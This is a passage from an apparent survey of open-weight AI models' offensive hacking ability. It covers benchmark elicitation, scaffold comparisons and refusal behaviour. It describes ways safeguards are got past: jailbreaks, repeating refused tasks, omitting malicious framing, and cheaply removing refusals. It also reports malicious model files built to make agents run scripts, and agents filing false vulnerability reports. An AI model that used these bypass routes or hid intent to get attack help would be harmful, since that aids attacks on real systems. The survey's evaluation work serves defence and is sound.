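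More recent runs with open-weight models also show that a first answer can understate what a model can do. McGrath (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, ran six models on a local server against a deliberately vulnerable web shop, with eight challenges and 100 attempts at each. The scaffold had one tool for sending web requests, another for encoding text, and no memory management. Google's gemma4 had the best result, passing 98.5 percent of its runs, but only 34.6 percent of those passes came on the first tool call. For Mistral's devstral-small-2, the figures were 95.6 and 77 percent.

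If McGrath had graded only the first call, devstral would have led with about 74 percent, and gemma4 would have come fourth with 34 percent. A first call is not quite the same as a chat answer, since some challenges require the agent to log in first. All the models had also seen the practice shop in training, but they still differed in how well they used feedback. On one challenge, the website rejected a badly formatted email address. Four models adapted and passed at least 99 percent of the time, but qwen3:32b often repeated the rejected input and passed 62 percent of the time.

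### How scores on InterCode CTF rose

A test with tools can also understate a model if the scaffold is poor. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students, into a benchmark for agents. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in 2023, and Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. Later that year, the EnIGMA agent solved 72 of 100.

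In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, reported solving 81 of 85 challenges. Their agents were simpler than EnIGMA.

Most of their changes were mundane. The original loop allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. The new loop kept the full history, allowed longer outputs and included software the model had tried to use. The model also had to write down its reasoning before each action. In the final version it had 30 turns and five attempts, and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, helped it plan.

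These gains did not depend on a newer model. In the original loop, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In the new loop, without the planning step, it solved 78 with five. Removing any single improvement from the final agent reduced the number of tasks it solved by two to eight, so no single change explains the result.

Turtayev and colleagues left 15 tasks out of the 95 percent score, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Counting all 15 as failures would lower the score to 81 percent, which is still twice GPT-4's original result. Their agent also sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, so some answers had probably been in the training data. When they told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks may have been easy. Memorised answers can't easily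 explain the whole rise, because GPT-4o had the same training in both loops.

Turtayev and colleagues tested only closed models, but open-weight models can do these tasks too. The mid-sized Qwen model that Wei and colleagues used solved an average of 58 percent of 36 InterCode tasks in a single attempt, before they tried to improve it.

Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, which tests AI models, in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking abilities than some models showed in pre-release testing.

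Government testers now examine some open models as agents. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two of them on InterCode CTF and Cybench. The models had a command line and Python, ten attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

### When a chat test overstates

A chat test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may describe an attack that it can't carry out. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all now old, on 1,996 multiple-choice questions built from published solutions to CTF tasks. The models got between 79 and 88 percent right, but their scores fell to between 30 and 52 percent on the same questions without the answer options.

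The multiple-choice format also hid a difference between the models. With the answer options shown, Llama 3, an open-weight model, scored 87 percent and GPT-4o scored 88. Without them, Llama 3 scored 37 percent and GPT-4o scored 51.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 88 percent on the questions but solved only 19.5 percent of CTF tasks, or 36.5 percent when it could look up relevant knowledge. Ji and colleagues found in the records of earlier agents that many had failed because they could not install a missing library or debug their own scripts.

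These results are consistent with the Naptime results because the tests have different standards. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by recognising an attack, which is easier than carrying one out. A single-reply exploitation test is harder than an agent's task because it requires a finished attack on the first try. The open-ended questions of Ji and colleagues were similarly strict, because an answer counted only if it would work unchanged.

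Research from 2026 suggests that agents now fail mostly at execution. Koyalwar ran open and closed models against 54 websites without giving them source code or hints, and read all 54 failures by hand. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right weakness but could not complete the attack. It failed to find the weakness in only one. One agent named the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because it encoded one character incorrectly.

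Deng and colleagues found much the same in their 200 failed runs. Only one category, covering 16 percent of the failures, included gaps in knowledge, along with misread output. Smaller models seem especially prone to failures of execution. *PentestChain* (2026) describes a recurring finding that small and mid-sized models can explain an attack correctly but still fail to carry it out with tools. In McGrath's tests, qwen3-coder could describe how to view another customer's shopping basket but often kept requesting its own.

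The gap also appears outside hacking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can predict that two players in a coordination game should take turns, yet fail to take turns when they play.

A high knowledge score doesn't prove that a model can carry out an attack. But if the model knows what to do, a low agent score is not very reassuring, because better scaffolding can fix some failures of execution. When Deng and colleagues gave the original PentestGPT the missing instructions for its tools, its score on the XBOW tasks rose from 27 to 38 percent. Ji and colleagues added a knowledge library and better tools to an agent, which then solved 73 of the 100 InterCode tasks, up from 39.

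Other failures may take more than that to fix. McGrath dropped three challenges that required an agent to extract data from a database over many dependent steps. qwen3.5, the only model with reported results, failed all 256 attempts, and McGrath suspects the scaffold's lack of memory was the cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved McGrath's challenges in under ten minutes. It had a much fuller scaffold but also used a more capable model, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

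Koyalwar could not tell how many failures came from a lack of skill and how many from an unlucky run or too few turns. Two ways of measuring this differed by a factor of about five. Koyalwar therefore treats the success rates as a minimum, but the successes also need checking, because half of them did not follow the intended path and in six challenges the flag could be obtained without any exploitation.

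## Does removing refusals matter once the model runs as an agent?

A model can also fail a hacking test by refusing to attempt it. But tests of recent open-weight models mostly show that, at least for technical hacking tasks, models that refuse most harmful requests in a chat refuse less often when run as agents, and uncensored versions aren't much more dangerous than the originals.

### One model, two refusal tests

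The clearest evidence comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release in June 2026 and ran it on their own servers without adding filters, as a private user would.

In the first test, CAISI sent the model 30 separate requests for help with tasks such as sabotage, planning attacks, writing exploits and getting past defences. Many hacking questions have legitimate uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's training, and used the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

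The second test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused to continue, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

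Ten tasks is a small sample. If the model refused a quarter of such tasks at random, it would still refuse none of the ten about 6 percent of the time. But each task gave it many chances to refuse. With even a 1 percent chance of refusal at each message, only about 5 percent of 300-message runs would finish without a refusal. Refusals must therefore be very rare on this kind of task, though all ten tasks concern the same program and are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

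### Why the agent kept going

CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, which is easy when a request includes a plan to hurt someone, but an ExploitBench task includes no such plan. The agent reads source code, runs a program, examines the crash and tries again, much as an engineer would when checking that a patch works. Even a finished exploit has an ordinary use, because it shows the developer how serious the flaw is.

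The purpose of the task may also have less influence on the model's responses late in a long run. After a hundred messages, most of the text in the model's context is code and tool output, the latest message is usually an error to fix, and no single step looks much worse than the one before it.

CAISI's two tests differ in purpose and format, so comparing them can't show how much each matters. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to give an agent an openly malicious goal and ask the same model a neutral technical question in a chat. CAISI's explanation suggests that purpose matters. Format may matter too, since the Singapore Consensus reports that agents are often more likely than chatbots to comply with harmful requests. An attacker can exploit both differences by running the model as an agent without stating the purpose.

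A high refusal rate in a chat shows that a model turns away people who state a bad intention, but it is poor evidence of what the model will do in a scaffold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, notes that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. It objects that such tests cover only the released version, which an attacker can alter. CAISI's result shows that the refusal rate can also mislead when nobody has altered the model.

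CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it only tried changing the prompts. It did not test any model with its trained refusals removed.

### Refusals in other agent tests

AISI saw the same pattern when it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), but repeating the task was enough to get past the refusals. A scaffold can repeat requests automatically, and if a model refuses a task at random half the time, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Repetition doesn't help if the model refuses the same request every time.

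SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. So refusals can stop hacking tasks. But a closed model's provider can add separate classifiers, and SaferAI's result doesn't show how often Opus would refuse without them.

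GLM-5.2 fails at many attacks, but it doesn't seem to fail because it refuses. In tests by the security company Irregular, it solved none of the challenges in a set of long attack scenarios, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploitation stage. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also describes open-ended research tasks in which the model inspected source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour without reaching the goal. An uncensored version would probably have failed at the same points.

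### How much removal can add

The effect of refusals on an agent's score can be written as a simple product. Let r be the share of tasks the model refuses and s the share it solves among those it attempts:

score = (1 − r) × s

Removing refusals can raise a model's score only by lowering its refusal rate. If the original model refuses 90 percent of requests, an uncensored version that refuses none will score higher as long as it keeps more than a tenth of the original's ability. If the original refuses nothing, removing refusals can't raise the score, and any loss of ability will lower it.

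When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025, the model refused to answer one set of written questions about biological threats and scored zero. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further on biology, it scored above the human expert baseline. Some of that gain came from greater ability, but the model would still have scored zero if it had kept refusing.

Wallace and colleagues report that the original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals offered no meaningful benefit. OpenAI's closed model o3, used for comparison, refused 0.7 percent of the time. The gpt-oss agents failed mostly because they wasted time on slow commands, made faulty tool calls, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Further training on hacking tasks also added little.

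These tests used CTF tasks and cyber ranges, where breaking in is the agreed purpose. A model has less reason to refuse a puzzle than an attack on a named company. The zero refusal rate therefore applies to technical work presented as an exercise, but an attacker can present real work the same way.

### What removal costs

Removing a model's refusals could damage its other behaviours. If it does, the uncensored version of a model that already complies would be a worse hacking agent than the original.

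OpenAI's result suggests that removing refusals can do little damage to a model's abilities. With only mild tuning, Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while maintaining the model's scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, they used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The result shows what a strong team can achieve, but people who upload uncensored models to public sites vary in skill and equipment, so a typical download may not do as well.

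GPQA also can't detect a small loss of ability that would matter to an agent. Its questions are multiple-choice and involve no tools or long sequences of actions. CAISI's GPQA score for GLM-5.2 has a margin of two points either way, so a one-point decline could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the alteration lowered an agent's chance of success at each step from 95 to 94 percent. Without retries, its chance of completing a 32-step attack would fall from 19 to 14 percent, a loss of more than a quarter. A good scaffold could hide most of that loss, since with one retry per step the chance would fall only from 92 to 89 percent.

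OpenAI also ran its version without refusals through the hacking tests. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints, so those tests could not show whether removing refusals had made the model worse at long attacks. The GPQA result does not show whether tool use over long runs holds up equally well after refusals are removed.

A fair measurement would use tasks that the original model never refuses, such as the ten from ExploitBench, and run the original and uncensored versions in the same scaffold and at the same numerical precision. Any difference beyond chance would then come from ability. Precision matters because many people run compressed copies, and compression alone can reduce ability. CAISI used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 and checked it by reproducing the developer's scores on two benchmarks.

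### Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3

A developer could respond to results like CAISI's by training a model to refuse harmful work as an agent. Z.AI took some steps towards this with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.AI wanted these protections to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs and authorised testing. Someone who runs the model privately gets only the trained refusals, not the screening or monitoring.

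Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so independent replication would be useful, but the finding fits what CAISI and SaferAI saw in the previous version.

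In a separate set of tests, Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals, and the model then complied with every harmful request. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removal at about $1,200, which is little compared with the cost of running such a large model for long. CAISI, for example, used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Someone who didn't want to pay for removal could use the simple techniques and succeed most of the time.

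Better refusal training would make removing refusals more valuable to an attacker, because the original model would refuse more tasks. It would not make removal much harder unless the developer also found a way to protect the refusals. People who lacked the skill to remove them could still download a version that someone else had altered.

### Where people find uncensored models

Uncensored models are easy to find. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The figure doesn't show how many of these models could carry out an attack, though some uploaders advertise theirs for offensive hacking. One publisher of an uncensored GLM-5.3 claims that the model still refuses 7.5 percent of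 harmful requests, which suggests that removal isn't always complete.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards was not necessarily designed for any of these. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking, but other models from the same publisher stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 without refusals. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and not others. A rule based on advertised purpose is easy to evade, since a publisher can rename the model and upload the same weights.

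People who download models labelled "uncensored" are also at risk. In November, Malspark found five sets of malicious model files on Hugging Face, at least four of them with "uncensored" or a similar word in their names. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two contained a Windows trojan and the other three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. The script attack is especially dangerous in a scaffold that runs whatever commands the model writes. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but a copy of one was still available on another service.

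Many people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A security team testing its own servers can lose hours when a model refuses because the work looks like a crime, and SaferAI could not complete a safety evaluation of Opus because of refusals. The developer of one removal tool says that most demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). That developer has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have counted the users. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, also accepts that these models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, though he thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks.

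Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that these benefits outweigh the risks, partly because publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, favours something between developers controlling everything and users removing nearly every limit, and wants research on customising models without removing all their safeguards.

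Defenders, like attackers, may not always need an uncensored version of a model. Removing refusals adds little if the model will already do technical security work as released. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in earlier in 2026.

### When "uncensored" matters

Removing refusals matters most when the harm is obvious from the request. If a beginner asks in a chat for help locking a company's files and demanding money, GLM-5.2 is likely to refuse and an uncensored version is likely to answer. Ransomware is hard to describe as anything else, and the publisher of one uncensored model advertises that testers used it to produce ransomware. Removing refusals also matters for an agent if its user types an openly criminal goal into the scaffold and the original model was trained well enough to refuse it.

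An experienced attacker can give an agent a vulnerable program and a technical goal without mentioning a victim. The original GLM-5.2 already complies with such requests, and an uncensored version might perform slightly worse. For this attacker, running the model where no provider can watch matters more than removing its refusals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use is central to the danger, and that criminals could manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in with only occasional attention.

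If Hugging Face deleted every model tagged as uncensored, beginners would have to look elsewhere, but experienced attackers could still download the original models from the same site.

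## How much does the scaffold add when the model stays the same?

An attacker who has downloaded a model still has to choose a scaffold for it, and published scores don't reliably show how much that choice matters. Researchers typically test a new scaffold with a newer model than earlier systems used, then report a higher score. The scaffold may explain the improvement, but the new model might have scored just as well in a much simpler scaffold. Dhakal and colleagues call this the attribution problem. Papers also differ in their budgets, tools and tasks, which makes the scaffold's effect even harder to isolate.

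Their remedy is to run a plain coding agent with the same model and subtract its score. They call the difference the architecture residual:

architecture residual = specialised scaffold's score − plain coding agent's score with the same model

Suppose a new system solves 80 percent of a set of tasks, its older rival solves 40 percent, and a plain coding agent using the new system's model solves 75 percent. The residual is the new system's lead over the plain agent, here only 5 points. Dhakal and colleagues treat a residual of up to 5 points as practical equality and one above 15 as a substantial advantage. A residual can also be negative, which would mean that the model performs worse with the specialised parts than in the plain agent.

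### A plain agent on 104 web tasks

In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues ran three plain coding agents, OpenCode, Pi and OpenAI's Codex, on the 104 XBOW web tasks. All three used GPT-5 and could spend at most $0.75 on a task. The researchers planted a new random flag before each run so that a memorised flag would be useless. Each agent attempted the full set twice. Codex did best, solving 70 tasks in each pass, so the researchers compared its results with the published scores of MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

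| Specialised scaffold | Model | Its score | Codex, average of two passes | Residual | Codex, solved in either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

Both specialised systems beat a single pass of Codex, but two Codex passes combined matched or beat both systems. Two passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, while MAPTA's run cost $21, so MAPTA got nearly the same result for less than half the money.

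Luck could account for part of these gaps. Codex solved 70 tasks in each GPT-5 pass, but it solved only 59 tasks both times and another 22 just once. If chance decided those 22, the total for a single pass has a standard deviation of about 3.3 tasks. (A task with success probability p differs between two passes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice its variance in one pass, so 22 differences imply a variance of about 11.) MAPTA's lead of ten tasks is therefore probably real. PentestGPT V2's lead is less certain because its 85 percent is the best of three trials. Deng and colleagues report an average of 83 percent, which would reduce the residual to about 3 points.

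Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either specialised system, so the comparison mixes results from different laboratories with different budgets. They also had to repair about 40 of the targets. They tested only OpenAI's models, which probably favours OpenAI's own coding agent.

Codex was then given extra instructions on how to test a website's security. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in two passes with a detailed task prompt, and 60 and 68 with a rewritten system prompt. Both versions cost more than the unmodified agent. A better prompt may exist, but neither of these was a substitute for a specialised scaffold.

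Changing the model had a much larger effect. With GPT-5.5, the same plain agent solved 96 tasks (92.3 percent) in each pass. This was 25 points above its score with GPT-5 and slightly above PentestGPT V2's best result with any model, 91 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit of $5 per task, but it solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, so the larger budget explains little of the gain.

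### The choice of baseline

The residual depends heavily on which plain agent is the baseline. With GPT-5, OpenCode averaged 53 percent and Pi averaged 50. If Dhakal and colleagues had used either of them instead of Codex, MAPTA's residual would have been 24 or 27 points, which they would have called substantial. The range of scores among the three plain agents is larger than the difference between MAPTA and the best of them.

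Other evidence also shows large differences between plain agents. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compares Claude Code and OpenCode, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 70 matched operating-system kernel tasks. Claude Code solved 31 and OpenCode solved 20. Most of the difference came from one group of Linux tasks. OpenCode led six to five on the matched Windows tasks.

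Deng and colleagues also measured PentestGPT V2's parts against a much weaker baseline than Codex, a model with a command line and a simple prompt. With GPT-5.2, this baseline solved 54 percent of the XBOW tasks. Adding the tool interfaces raised the score to 68 percent, then adding the planner raised it to 77 percent and adding the memory raised it to 85 percent. The full scaffold therefore adds 31 points to this baseline, compared with 5 points when Codex is the baseline. The gain over Codex is smaller because a good coding agent seems to have most of the scaffold's benefits already.

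Older security scaffolds look even worse by this standard. Deng and colleagues also ran five of them with GPT-5, and the scaffolds solved 40 to 49 percent of the XBOW tasks. Codex averaged 67 percent with the same model, so the older scaffolds' residuals would be between −18 and −27 points. The results come from different laboratories, and the repairs to the targets may have made some tasks easier. Still, a gap this large suggests that a scaffold designed around an older model can hold back a newer one.

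Subtracting one score from another also assumes that the scaffold would add about as much to a different model, and research outside security gives reason to doubt that. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, but an advantage that appeared with Anthropic's models was too small to distinguish from zero with Google's and OpenAI's. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce scientific results, concludes that the effects of the scaffold and the model cannot be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits which solutions are available and the model determines how well the agent uses them. A residual measured on GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of what the same scaffold would add to an open-weight model.

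A scaffold can also have an effect that doesn't show in the total score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold may change which tasks an agent solves without raising the number solved, and recommends evaluating a model in several scaffolds.

### Five ways of arranging agents

David and Gervais ran every arrangement of agents themselves, which avoided comparisons between laboratories. Their April 2026 comparison of agent teams used 20 small programs, each with one planted vulnerability. Ten were web services and ten were compiled programs that accept network connections. The researchers tried five arrangements with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Kimi K2), and ran each combination on every program once with the source code visible and once with it hidden, for a total of 600 runs. The tools, prompts and budgets stayed the same, and a run counted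 as a success only if a conventional program confirmed that the attack had worked.

| Arrangement | Source visible | Source hidden | Overall | Cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 68.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working separately, best result kept | 75.0% | 53.3% | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.8% | $0.212 |
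| Central planner with specialists | 53.3% | 20.0% | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Planner and a second branch | 71.7% | 31.7% | 51.7% | $0.155 |

Three separate agents beat a single agent by 20.0 points when the source code was hidden, but by only 6.7 when it was visible. The smaller gain may be close to zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 15 points. The difference is probably because agents reading the same 30 lines of code tend to notice the same flaw, while agents probing a program from outside have to guess where to look, and their different guesses cover more of the program.

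The arithmetic is consistent with the earlier explanation that the advantage comes from having three attempts. If a single agent had a 33.3 percent chance on every hidden-source target, three independent attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)³). The actual rate was 53 percent, because the targets varied widely in difficulty and extra attempts add little on targets where the agent nearly always fails. The extra attempts made each confirmed vulnerability about two and a half times as expensive.

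The central planner's poor result is weak evidence against planning in general, because its team could not go back to the planner's other guesses. The targets were also only 15 to 44 lines long, and an agent has little use for memory or a division of labour on programs that short.

More structure can also make an agent more consistent. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa et al., 2026) tested three scaffolds with GPT-5 on 30 of the XBOW tasks, with three runs per task. The first was a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject the agent's next action, and the third also added a planner that explored the website first. Each scaffold solved 19 tasks in at least one run, but successful runs rose from 45 of 90 with the single agent to 50 with the evaluator and 53 with the planner. The total gain of about 9 percentage points is close to MAPTA's residual.

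The average cost of a run also fell from $0.90 to $0.59, partly because the version with the planner stopped sooner on hopeless tasks, though it took nearly three times as long. An attacker who can try repeatedly would gain little from this structure except lower costs, while one with a single chance would gain more. The model again mattered most, since the single agent solved only nine tasks with the older GPT-4.1.

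### ARTEMIS on a live university network

The tests so far are short, and a scaffold might show a benefit only on a much larger target. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack it and asked them to spend at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS.

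ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps notes and a long to-do list. It starts sub-agents, which are modified copies of Codex, as needed, up to eight at once in this test. A separate module writes instructions for each one. Before ARTEMIS submits a vulnerability, a triage module checks that it is relevant and new, then tries to reproduce it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts another session. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

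Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity. The best professional earned 111.4 points. ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points when it used a mixture of closed models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and nine of its eleven submissions were valid. With GPT-5 alone, it earned 53.2 points, ahead of five of the ten professionals, and six of its eleven submissions were valid.

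Three of the scaffolds produced results with the same model, GPT-5. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent, a simple research agent, 19.4. Since ARTEMIS's sub-agents are versions of Codex, its 14.6-point lead over Codex roughly measures what the supervisor and other additions contribute. But Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS ran for about 30 times as long. Part of the lead may come just from running longer, and a short script that restarted Codex for ten hours might recover some of it, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

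On the ordinary puzzles in Cybench, by contrast, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had expected little gain because ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation, not knowledge of security.

Some rival scaffolds scored zero for reasons unrelated to skill. Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance because its sequence of tasks was too rigid. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. Comparisons of scaffolds on closed models can therefore reflect whether each scaffold triggers refusals. An uncensored model would remove that difference and might change the ranking.

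ARTEMIS submitted more false reports than the professionals did. In one case it reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned "200 OK", but the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw in a remote-control web page that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server whose pages modern browsers wouldn't load because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on that server, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line, where the browser restriction didn't apply.

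The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. The cheaper version had weaker results, so the saving is smaller than it looks.

Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. The study was limited to one live test, and the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. There were too few runs for statistical tests, and the team that built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring.

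### Evidence from open-weight models

Almost all of this evidence comes from closed models. David and Gervais's three models included Kimi K2, which has open weights, but the other comparisons above used only closed models.

The most direct evidence on open-weight models comes from an ablation, an experiment that switches parts of a system on and off to see what each one contributes. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) gave an agent an ordinary account on each of 12 Linux machines and tested whether it could become administrator. They started with a simple loop of up to 40 rounds and added five techniques: reasoning before each command, retrieval of reference material, a checklist of places to look, a shortened history, and a step in which the model analyses the latest output. They also tested a one-line hint that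 pointed to the right part of the system. One of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes refused, so they used an uncensored version.

The table shows how many of the 12 tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Simple loop | Hint only | Techniques only | Techniques and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (open-weight) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
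| Llama 3.1 70B (open-weight) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Probst and colleagues report that the techniques and hints together raised the two small models from 8 to 67 percent, the same score as GPT-4o with hints. Without hints, the techniques helped each open-weight model solve only one more task, which could easily be luck. The small models mostly failed to discover the weakness, but once they had a hint about where to look, the techniques helped them exploit it. This agrees with the hint experiment on ARTEMIS, although the models are very different. A human could supply such hints, and Probst and colleagues note that ordinary scanning tools produce similar ones.

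With hints on, Probst and colleagues also tested every useful combination of the techniques on the 8B model. The analysis step helped most. It raised the number of solved tasks from two to six by itself, and the best combination, which added reasoning and retrieval, solved eight. These models date from 2024, and newer ones already reason before they act, so the reasoning technique would probably add less today. But they expect the analysis step to remain useful because models still overlook evidence in their own tool output.

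Experiments that change only the scaffold are rare. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers 360 runs of open-weight models on local machines, but its twelve configurations differ in the model's generation, architecture and compression, not in the scaffold.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the security firm Alias Robotics, offers some indirect evidence. It reports a test of the firm's own mid-capability model, which runs on a customer's hardware, in five scaffolds. On 33 Cybench tasks, versions of Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, and a third general coding agent solved ten. The firm's two security scaffolds solved ten and seven, though the one that solved seven had strict limits on spending and turns. The firm sells security agents, so it had no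 obvious reason to favour this result. Four of the scaffolds running side by side solved 17 tasks between them, and 19 when they could share their findings.

### Do better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

These results may mean that scaffolds make up for weaknesses that better models no longer have. GPT-5.5 in a plain agent outscored every specialised system in Dhakal and colleagues' comparison, and the five older scaffolds appear to do worse than no specialised scaffold. Deng and colleagues add that these five scaffolds' scores converged as models improved, but the evidence is thin. On the XBOW tasks, the gap between the best and worst fell from 12 points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5, but it was 11 when they ran four of the five with GPT-5.2.

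The gain from scaffolds also shrinks partly because stronger plain agents leave less room for improvement. When a plain agent solves 92 percent of the tasks, a scaffold can add at most 8 points. MAPTA's gain of 9.6 points equals 29 percent of the tasks that Codex failed with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's gain of 5.2 points equals 26 percent of the tasks that Codex failed with GPT-5.2. By this measure, the specialised scaffolds' advantage fell only slightly, although PentestGPT V2's share drops to 16 percent if its average score is used instead of its best.

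In Probst and colleagues' tests without hints, GPT-4o mini gained four tasks from the scaffolding techniques, while the two smallest models gained one each. If scaffolds mainly made up for weak models, the weakest should have gained the most. A model probably needs some skill before it can use what a scaffold offers, so the benefit may be greatest for models of middling ability.

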